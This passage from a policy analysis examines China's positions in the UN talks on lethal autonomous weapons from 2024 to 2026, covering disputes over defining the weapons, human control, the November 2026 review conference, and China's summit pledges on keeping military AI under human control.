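China's formula also doesn't specify who decides when conditions are mature. Because the forum works by consensus, any party can say that they are not, whether the group is trying to agree on a characterisation, open negotiations or adopt the result.

China's formula was tested in September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a final report that included a characterisation. This seemed to satisfy at least one of China's two conditions. The following week, according to a United Nations transcript, Austria told the committee preparing the November conference that the agreed elements should now become the basis of a mandate to negotiate, and that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. China welcomed the report and said it supported the continuous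 development of rules within the Convention. But it asked only for "a mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, and did not say that the time for a binding instrument had come.

The statement was only a few sentences long, and any mandate had to be acceptable to everyone. Still, China did not use it to say that conditions were ripening, though it easily could have.

China's insistence on keeping the talks in the CCW is less unusual than its formula. At the same meeting, Russia said that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Britain called the Convention "uniquely suited" to the work. The CCW has the advantage that the main military powers belong to it. When it failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, supporters of a ban concluded treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. A treaty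 on autonomous weapons made in the same way would probably have stricter terms than one made within the CCW, but it probably wouldn't bind the PLA.

### What counts as identifying a target

The Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text during the second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from that November and several revisions from 2025. By March 2026 the text described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weaponry combined with other technology so that it can identify, select and engage targets while no operator intervenes.

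According to a United Nations transcript, China said on 2 March that all three functions were core features of such weapons and welcomed the return of "identify", which earlier drafts had left out. Several other governments disliked the word. Pakistan gave the clearest explanation of the danger, warning that a government could argue that the engineers who loaded the target profiles had done the identifying and that the weapon merely acted on their data, even though it chose and struck targets by itself. In den Bosch tried to rule out this argument with a new subparagraph, under which a weapon stayed in the category even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets.

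China called this wording "rather vague" and asked whether setting the parameters amounted to human intervention. If it did, China argued, the weapon was not autonomous and the subparagraph contradicted the main definition. China proposed discussing the subparagraph further or deleting it.

India raised a similar question. It distinguished between weapons given a fixed target and weapons given conditions to check against whatever they detect. For example, a missile fired at one particular truck has a fixed target, while a drone set to attack any truck of a certain shape within 10 km has to check each truck it finds. India thought that only the second kind of weapon belonged in the category.

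China did not offer such a distinction. Someone has to write the target profile of every autonomous weapon, so if writing one counted as human intervention, almost no weapon would qualify as autonomous. China did not explicitly argue that it counts, but deleting the subparagraph would have left governments free to argue this.

By August the chair had replaced his one sentence with two. Under the first, a weapon stayed in the category even if a person had designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, a weapon fell outside the category if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. The United States had proposed a sentence very similar to the second in March.

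The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August session, records that China found the general structure and the exclusion useful but wanted to delete the first sentence, which it said might cover weapons that people do direct, such as missiles. In den Bosch replied that removing parts of the package "would really tear apart the text".

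In March, Russia had also wanted to delete the equivalent passage, but in August it called the new version an elegant balance and warned that further changes would set the group back. Four days before the final session ended, China was asking for more on this point than Russia was.

The deletion would have left nothing in the text to rule out the permissive readings of the second sentence that other delegations already feared. The Red Cross warned that "group of targets" might be read to mean all tanks. A commander could then name the category, release the weapon over a wide area and claim to have chosen the targets. Pakistan made the same objection and said that the second sentence could undo the first. Brazil was also worried about time, because someone may choose a specific target for a loitering munition that then searches for hours or days while civilians move into the area.

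China's amendment appears to have failed, because the version agreed on 4 September still covered weapons whose users specify only a class of targets.

### Weapons in use for decades

The United States told the March session that the category of autonomous weapons includes weapons that states have used "for decades and without legal controversy". Its examples were air defences, close-in guns, loitering munitions and active protection systems, which shoot down rockets fired at tanks. Later that morning, China said that states should not try to bring long-standing conventional weapons into the category, because humanitarian law already governs them. China repeated this in August.

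The United States and China disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, but each position protects weapons its own armed forces already have. The American definition includes the guns that defend American warships. No navy will accept a ban on a category that broad, so the discussion moves to how to use such weapons responsibly, which suits the American preference for voluntary rules. China limits the category to new and alarming weapons, so a state can support banning some of them without giving up anything in service. This suits China's approach of a binding ban on a small class. These motives are inferred from the effects of each position, and neither delegation stated them.

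Norway thought both sides attached too much importance to the category. It argued that the characterisation only marks out what states will examine and "doesn't in itself impose anything". Later paragraphs can ban one weapon, restrict another and leave a third alone. I find this persuasive as a matter of drafting, but governments would have to trust that the later paragraphs will not restrict their weapons heavily. China had said in March that a definition could be too broad, but also so narrow that it left loopholes. But every change China requested to the characterisation in the March and August debates would have narrowed it or left more room for a narrow reading.

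### Whether the weapon must be built to kill people

The name of the talks has included the word "lethal" from the start, but states disagree about whether it limits the scope of the talks. Austria and New Zealand wanted to drop the word, and France pointed out that humanitarian law does not define lethality. The chair compromised by keeping the word in the name and adding that a weapon could count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if a particular use only injured people or damaged objects.

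China considers lethality an intrinsic property of these weapons. In March, China and India asked to return to the wording of May 2025, and South Korea was willing to do so. In August, China sided with Russia and proposed that the paragraph begin by stating that the weapons "are designed to be used to kill people" and are capable of doing so. Russia's amendment would have limited the category to attacks "causing death to a person". The United States and India wanted the milder phrase "with lethal force".

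The table compares the August draft with the same text after China's deletion and addition. China did not discuss these examples, and the results are interpretations of the wording.

| Weapon | August draft | With China's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one tank that its crew has chosen | Outside | Outside |
| Munition sent to attack any tank in an area for six hours | Inside, unless "group of targets" covers it | Arguable, since a tank has a crew but the weapon looks for vehicles |
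| Munition that hunts radars | Inside | Probably outside, since its purpose is to destroy radars |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at missiles | Inside | Outside |
| Drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them | Inside | Inside |

China's version of the category would mainly cover weapons that target people. The Red Cross most wants to ban these autonomous weapons, so a narrow category could in principle support a valuable treaty. But China would then use its five characteristics to decide which weapons in the category are unacceptable. The drone that searches for soldiers would be in the category, but China would not ban it if its operators could recall it or if it could tell soldiers from civilians.

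The word "designed" creates another gap. Switzerland objected that it shifts attention from what a weapon can do to its stated purpose. A manufacturer could describe a drone as an anti-vehicle weapon, and an army could later load it with images of people. Like China, Israel and India preferred "designed to", partly because older protocols of the Convention use similar language. The American version would have closed part of the gap by covering "design or intended use". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, was openly reluctant to use the word, and the final version disregards design purpose. China lost this argument too but still joined the consensus.

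### Human judgment and control

The draft that experts discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint. Control concerns what people can do to a weapon, such as limiting where it operates or switching it off. Judgment concerns what they must consider, including whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. "Context appropriate" means that how much of each is needed depends on the weapon and the circumstances. For example, a drone over a town may need far more supervision after launch than a torpedo in an empty stretch of ocean.

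Supporters like the phrase because one fixed rule would be too strict for the torpedo or too lax for the drone. Its weakness is that each army decides what its own context requires. At informal consultations early in the year, one delegation wanted to make the phrase a test, prohibiting any system that does not allow for the control it describes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Canada argued that presetting a weapon's targets does not by itself provide the judgment that proportionality and precautions require. Norway agreed that presetting targets may not be enough, but did not expect the requirement to cause problems for existing weapons that rely on it.

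China did not comment on the phrase in its interventions of 2 March and 31 August, which were about the characterisation. Its earlier papers give mixed evidence of its view. In 2022 it said that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. That is stricter than a context-dependent rule, which might let a submerged torpedo run without a communications link. But the 2022 paper didn't require a person to judge each attack, and in 2016 China had rejected the term "human judgement" as too vague.

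The final report nevertheless requires both. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the agreed elements include control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, as well as measures that specify how people exercise them. China accepted and praised the report, joining a consensus that relies on the word "judgement", which it had rejected ten years earlier. The concession is small, because the report is not binding and leaves states plenty of room to interpret the word. But it is one of the few points on which China has visibly moved towards the position of the states that want stronger rules.

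### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. It adds that the United States preferred voluntary norms and had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding result, and that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

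The conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty got the shorter timetable and a text to work towards, but their opponents avoided any commitment to a binding one. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

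JURIST attributes the failure to the United States and Russia and does not mention China. Løvold's account of the last night blames the same two countries. This is reasonable evidence that China did not lead the opposition, but little evidence about whether it helped, because a delegation that shares an objection can stay silent while another makes it. China's statements at the conference itself are not established, so any judgement has to rest mainly on what China did before it.

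That earlier record suggests that China made the text somewhat harder to finish but did not stop it. China tried to narrow the characterisation in March and again in the final week, then accepted a version without its main changes. In September, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States as examples.

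China also stayed out of the group that was pushing hardest for negotiations. On 31 August Brazil spoke for 39 parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The parties did not insist that the instrument be binding, so China could have joined them without going beyond its own policy. Britain, India, Russia and the United States were not among the 39 either.

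The November result almost exactly matches what China asked for in September. It keeps the work in the CCW, relies on consensus, and leaves the question of binding force for later. China may have worked for this outcome, or it may simply have been comfortable with where the talks stood when the others ran out of time.

### Whether China gets credit without paying for it

Critics of this record can argue that China gets credit from other governments and campaigners for supporting a ban, while the consensus rule ensures that Russia or the United States will block it before China has to give anything up.

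China would give up almost nothing under the narrow ban it has proposed, even if every state accepted it tomorrow. The charge is therefore wrong on one point, because China doesn't need Russia or the United States to block its proposal. The consensus rule protects China from the broader ban that other states want, for example on all autonomous weapons that target people. China can also prevent that ban itself by saying that states have not yet agreed on the scope.

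A better version of the charge is that people credit China with supporting "a ban" when they have a much broader ban in mind than China does. There is fairly good evidence for this. China's support has become conditional, it has abstained at least twice when a majority vote could have given the idea some momentum, and its amendments would have narrowed the category of weapons covered. The amendments reveal more than general declarations of support, because a government can freely praise a treaty it expects others to block, but when it asks the chair to delete a sentence, it is trying to change what the text will do.

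China's defenders can point out that it has stayed in the talks and supported a binding instrument in principle, while Russia and the United States rejected new binding rules. The rolling text would also prohibit some weapons and regulate others, as China recommended in 2022, although other states proposed this too. China helped pay for ten delegates to attend the August session through the Convention's sponsorship programme. Most importantly, it accepted a consensus report that it could have blocked over the sentence it disliked.

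Attending meetings and sponsoring delegates does not limit the PLA, and being the only state to block the report would have damaged the reputation that China's critics say it is protecting. But China's presence in the talks is valuable whatever its motives. Ukraine told the August session that the effectiveness of any instrument will depend on whether states are ready to accept it. A weaker text that applies to the PLA could restrain more weapons than a stronger one that does not, provided it forbids something China might otherwise do.

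Neither side can prove its case while Russia and the United States object to a treaty, because China would say it supports one whether or not it was sincere. The next two years offer better tests. China could say that the consensus on a characterisation has met its first condition, and then name what is still missing from the second. It could also propose treaty language for a ban on weapons that target people. If the United States and Russia softened their opposition and China then added new conditions, the charge of insincerity would look much stronger.

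China could also promise unilaterally that the PLA will never develop or use a weapon with the five characteristics, since the consensus rule does not apply to a government's promises about its own military.

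## Pledges of human control outside the treaty talks, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 China has promised several times to keep people in control of its weapons, without waiting for consensus in the Geneva treaty talks. It has made these promises at summits, in policy papers and in talks with American presidents. Nearly all of them use some form of the phrase "under human control", which could mean that a person approves an attack, supervises it or is merely able to stop it.

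### Three summits and an American declaration

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed its call to action. They agreed that people remain responsible for decisions when they use military AI, and that human oversight should take account of limits on people's time and capacities. Time is the limit for the ship's officer who has 22 seconds before a missile arrives and needs 15 of them to check it. But the governments set no minimum time for a decision and didn't require anyone to approve an attack.

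At the same summit the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The declaration calls for legal reviews, testing, training and safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack either. The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the final version of November 2023.

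In October 2023, between those two versions, Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It deals mostly with civilian AI, but it also asks states, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. It calls for AI to always remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, note a similar complaint in a 2022 Chinese paper and connect it to fear of being cut off from foreign technology. That fear gave China a reason to stay out of a declaration written in Washington, regardless of what the declaration required of weapons.

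The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". It called for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed it. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, nevertheless told the summit that relevant weapon systems must always remain under human control. He also said that China would continue to develop military AI, stay out of an arms race and "maintain policy transparency".

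China's foreign ministry did not explain the refusal in its account of the summit. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused because it doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the declaration to offset the advantage of countries that had developed the technology early, and feared that the declaration would entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and wanted to keep its freedom to develop and deploy military AI, and that neither Beijing nor Washington could be sure the other would obey rules that are so hard to verify.

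The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it also applies to China. Su and Yuan point out that China's 2021 paper on military AI did not define a "responsible way" to develop it. Wanting freedom to deploy is a more worrying reason, although Jin attributes much the same motive to the United States. These explanations come from a journalist and may not be the government's.

None of the reasons is specific to human control, and China could probably have signed all four documents without changing any of its weapons. Its refusals and its signature in The Hague are therefore both weak evidence of whether the PLA will keep people involved in decisions.

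### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The most specific pledge came from a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not mention human control in that context.

This was a change for China. The United States, Britain and France had already made their own commitments on nuclear weapons, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. But the American commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, was broader. It kept a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That includes the warning and analysis the president receives beforehand and what happens after the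 order, while the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself.

Chinese researchers have written about all of these stages. Su and Yuan quote a Chinese text that lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons, and the Lima pledge would affect each differently:

- **Intelligence and advice.** Software could identify an attack faster and predict where an enemy might deploy its weapons. The pledge doesn't cover this.
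- **Command and control.** AI could improve the systems that carry information and orders. The pledge would matter only if software could issue the order to fire.
- **More autonomous launchers.** A launcher could choose its own route and prepare itself to fire after a person had given the order. The pledge would rule out a launcher that fired without one.

The text describes possibilities and doesn't show that China has built any of them. But China could plausibly use AI in early warning, since its 2015 defence white paper listed better early warning and faster response as priorities for its nuclear forces.

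A faulty warning can defeat the purpose of the pledge even when a person decides whether to launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on one tense day is 1 in 1,000. The warning software detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. When an alarm sounds, there is only about a 9% chance that the attack is real, because false alarms are about ten times as common as true ones. A leader who has heard that the software is "99% accurate" may think the attack is almost certain and order a launch. That launch would satisfy the pledge because a human ordered it. Petrov avoided this mistake in 1983 partly because he had his own reasons to doubt the warning, which a leader who sees only the software's conclusion might not have.

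The pledge also doesn't cover conventional weapons, even where they could lead to nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If software launched one with a conventional warhead, China would not have broken the pledge, but the country under attack might not know which warhead the missile carried. An autonomous conventional attack on the other side's radars or command posts could cause the same confusion.

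Neither leader offered a way to check the pledge. Inspectors would need to see launch procedures and software, which are among any state's most closely guarded secrets. China will probably keep the promise anyway, because Xi has strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the pledge probably changed little. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation had followed by Trump's first summit with Xi in 2026.

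### What China told other governments in 2025 and 2026

China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, its first in 20 years. It largely restated China's positions on military AI, including prudence, opposition to the pursuit of absolute military advantage, and human control of weapons. A white paper has more authority than a spokesperson's remark because it sets out the position of the whole government. This one did not specify who in the PLA may authorize a weapon to attack, or when.

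The defence ministry used stronger language on 11 March 2026, when a journalist asked its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that Jiang wanted all relevant weapon systems under human control. He objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions".

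Jiang's objections go further than China's proposed treaty ban. His objection to giving algorithms power over life and death would seem to cover a drone that searches for soldiers and attacks them without approval, even if it had the recall command that would keep it outside the ban. His remark about war decisions also covers decision-support systems, which the ban leaves out. The word "excessively" leaves room for a great deal of such software, but China had rarely acknowledged in public that advice from a machine could be a problem.

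If the PLA adopted these objections as rules, it would have to reject its own researchers' 2019 proposal to let AI authorise attacks in many tactical fights. There is no sign that it has done so. Jiang was criticising the United States and announced no limit on Chinese forces. The Central Military Commission, not his ministry, commands those forces. The following month, the Commission's newspaper used the same war with Iran to argue that the PLA should adopt AI faster.

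The foreign ministry returned to more general language that autumn. On 8 October its arms control director, Sun Xiaobo, gave the UN's First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), he said that humans must remain "the ultimate responsible actors". That phrase concerns who is responsible for an attack, and a commander can be responsible for a strike even if a drone chose the target two hours after launch and the commander never saw it.

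Li, Jiang and Sun all limited the promise to "relevant" weapon systems, and none is reported to have explained which weapons those are. The word could cover every weapon that uses AI to select targets, which would make the promise broad. If it covers only the weapons that China already considers dangerous, the promise adds little to the Geneva position.

### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When a reporter asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two governments also agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which US treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced and China's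 foreign ministry then confirmed.

Trump seemed less interested in September. On the day of his second summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet the White House left the talks with two practical steps: the governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)), and their dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. China's account focused on continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*).

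The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the parties to the CCW were still negotiating in Geneva. Three accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI differ considerably.

| | Xi, in the Chinese account | Trump, to reporters | Bessent, on television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main point | AI should always remain under human control | AI needs safety rules or "minimum guardrails", depending on the report | Humans should always be involved in military decisions |
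| Who holds this view | Xi | Both leaders, according to Trump | Both leaders, according to Bessent |
| Does it cover weapons? | Not mentioned | Not specified | Yes |
| Official written record | Yes, as Xi's own remark | None known | None known |

The Chinese account is the only primary text of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report presents this as Xi's advice to both countries. It uses the phrase "The two sides agreed" for a plan to build a more stable relationship, but it records no agreement on AI and doesn't mention AI's military use.

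Reports of Trump's remarks differ on whether the leaders reached an agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish guardrails, while News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports only that they want to work together on rules. Without a published text, it is impossible to tell which report is more accurate.

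The next day, in an interview with CNBC, Bessent made the most far-reaching claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

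These are different commitments. Suppose a Chinese commander orders a blockade of Taiwan and releases 40 drones that choose which ships to attack. The rule about launching operations is satisfied, because a person launched this one. Whether the drones break the rule about major actions depends on whether sinking one ship is major. The rule about any military decision appears to cover the choice of each ship, but "involved" might mean only that an officer wrote the target list beforehand. A strict reading of this rule would stop both navies from using their defence guns in automatic mode, and it is very unlikely that either leader agreed to that.

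The rule about launching operations is the easiest for both sides to accept. It fits the 2019 proposal and the American directive, neither of which requires a person to approve each strike. An agreement in those terms would let either army leave most of the disputed decisions to software.

There is some reason to believe Bessent, since China confirmed what he said about the AI dialogue after the Beijing summit, and official accounts of summits often leave things out. But he also listed the agreement among the main achievements of the trip, which gave him a reason to make it sound firm. No known written statement from either government records the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), written nine days after the meeting, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The leaders probably discussed the subject and said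 something general that both could accept, but that isn't enough to count as a Chinese commitment on conventional weapons.

### The pledges on the same four points

The table covers China's own statements and the documents it declined to endorse. "Undefined" means that the pledge mentions human control without specifying how much.

| Pledge | China's position | Decisions covered | Degree of human control | Legally binding? | Can outsiders check it? |
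|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Military AI in general | Responsibility and oversight | No | No |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Did not endorse | Military AI in general | Safeguards such as switching a system off | No | No |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Its own | AI in general | Undefined | No | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Military AI, including the use of force | "Appropriate" involvement | No | No |
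| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Accepted | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A person decides | No | No |
| White paper, November 2025 | Its own | Military AI in general | Undefined | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Military AI in general | Human responsibility | No | No |
| Defence ministry, March 2026 | Its own | Weapons and, loosely, war decisions | Algorithms should not decide who dies; otherwise undefined | No | No |
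| First Committee, October 2026 | Its own | "Relevant" weapons | Responsibility; otherwise undefined | No | No |
| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Its own | AI in general | Undefined | No | No |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Unconfirmed | Any military decision, or only major ones | "Involved" | No | No |

Only the nuclear pledge is clear about what a person must do, and it covers a decision that leaders have little wish to delegate to machines. China has promised least on tactical attacks, where speed gives armies the strongest reason to remove people from the decision. The March statement comes closest to a pledge on such attacks, but a spokesperson made it when asked about another country.

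The last two columns show weaknesses in the American texts too. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing in June 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that he thought states broadly agreed on human control over the use of force and on keeping AI out of nuclear command. He suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that China and the United States would discuss it. A threshold such as "a swarm that picks new targets after losing its link" would be much clearer than "human control", but each side would still have to believe the other's account of its software.

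China could make some improvements without inspectors. It promised "policy transparency" in A Coruña, and it could begin by publishing a rule on which officers may let a weapon select targets, as the United States has done in Directive 3000.09. Other governments could compare the rule with what they see in exercises, and Chinese officers could cite it if a superior told them to ignore it, although publishing the rule wouldn't prove that the army follows it.

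The channel for AI incidents could also help. If a Chinese drone struck an American ship, Washington could ask whether a person had approved the attack and request the drone's log. Beijing might refuse or lie, but a government that expects the question has a reason to keep such logs and to know the answer. Knowing it matters in the first hours after an accident, when the other side is deciding whether to shoot back.

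Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could settle the doubt about Shenzhen by publishing one sentence, in Chinese and English, that defines a "major" military action and makes clear whether a person must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.
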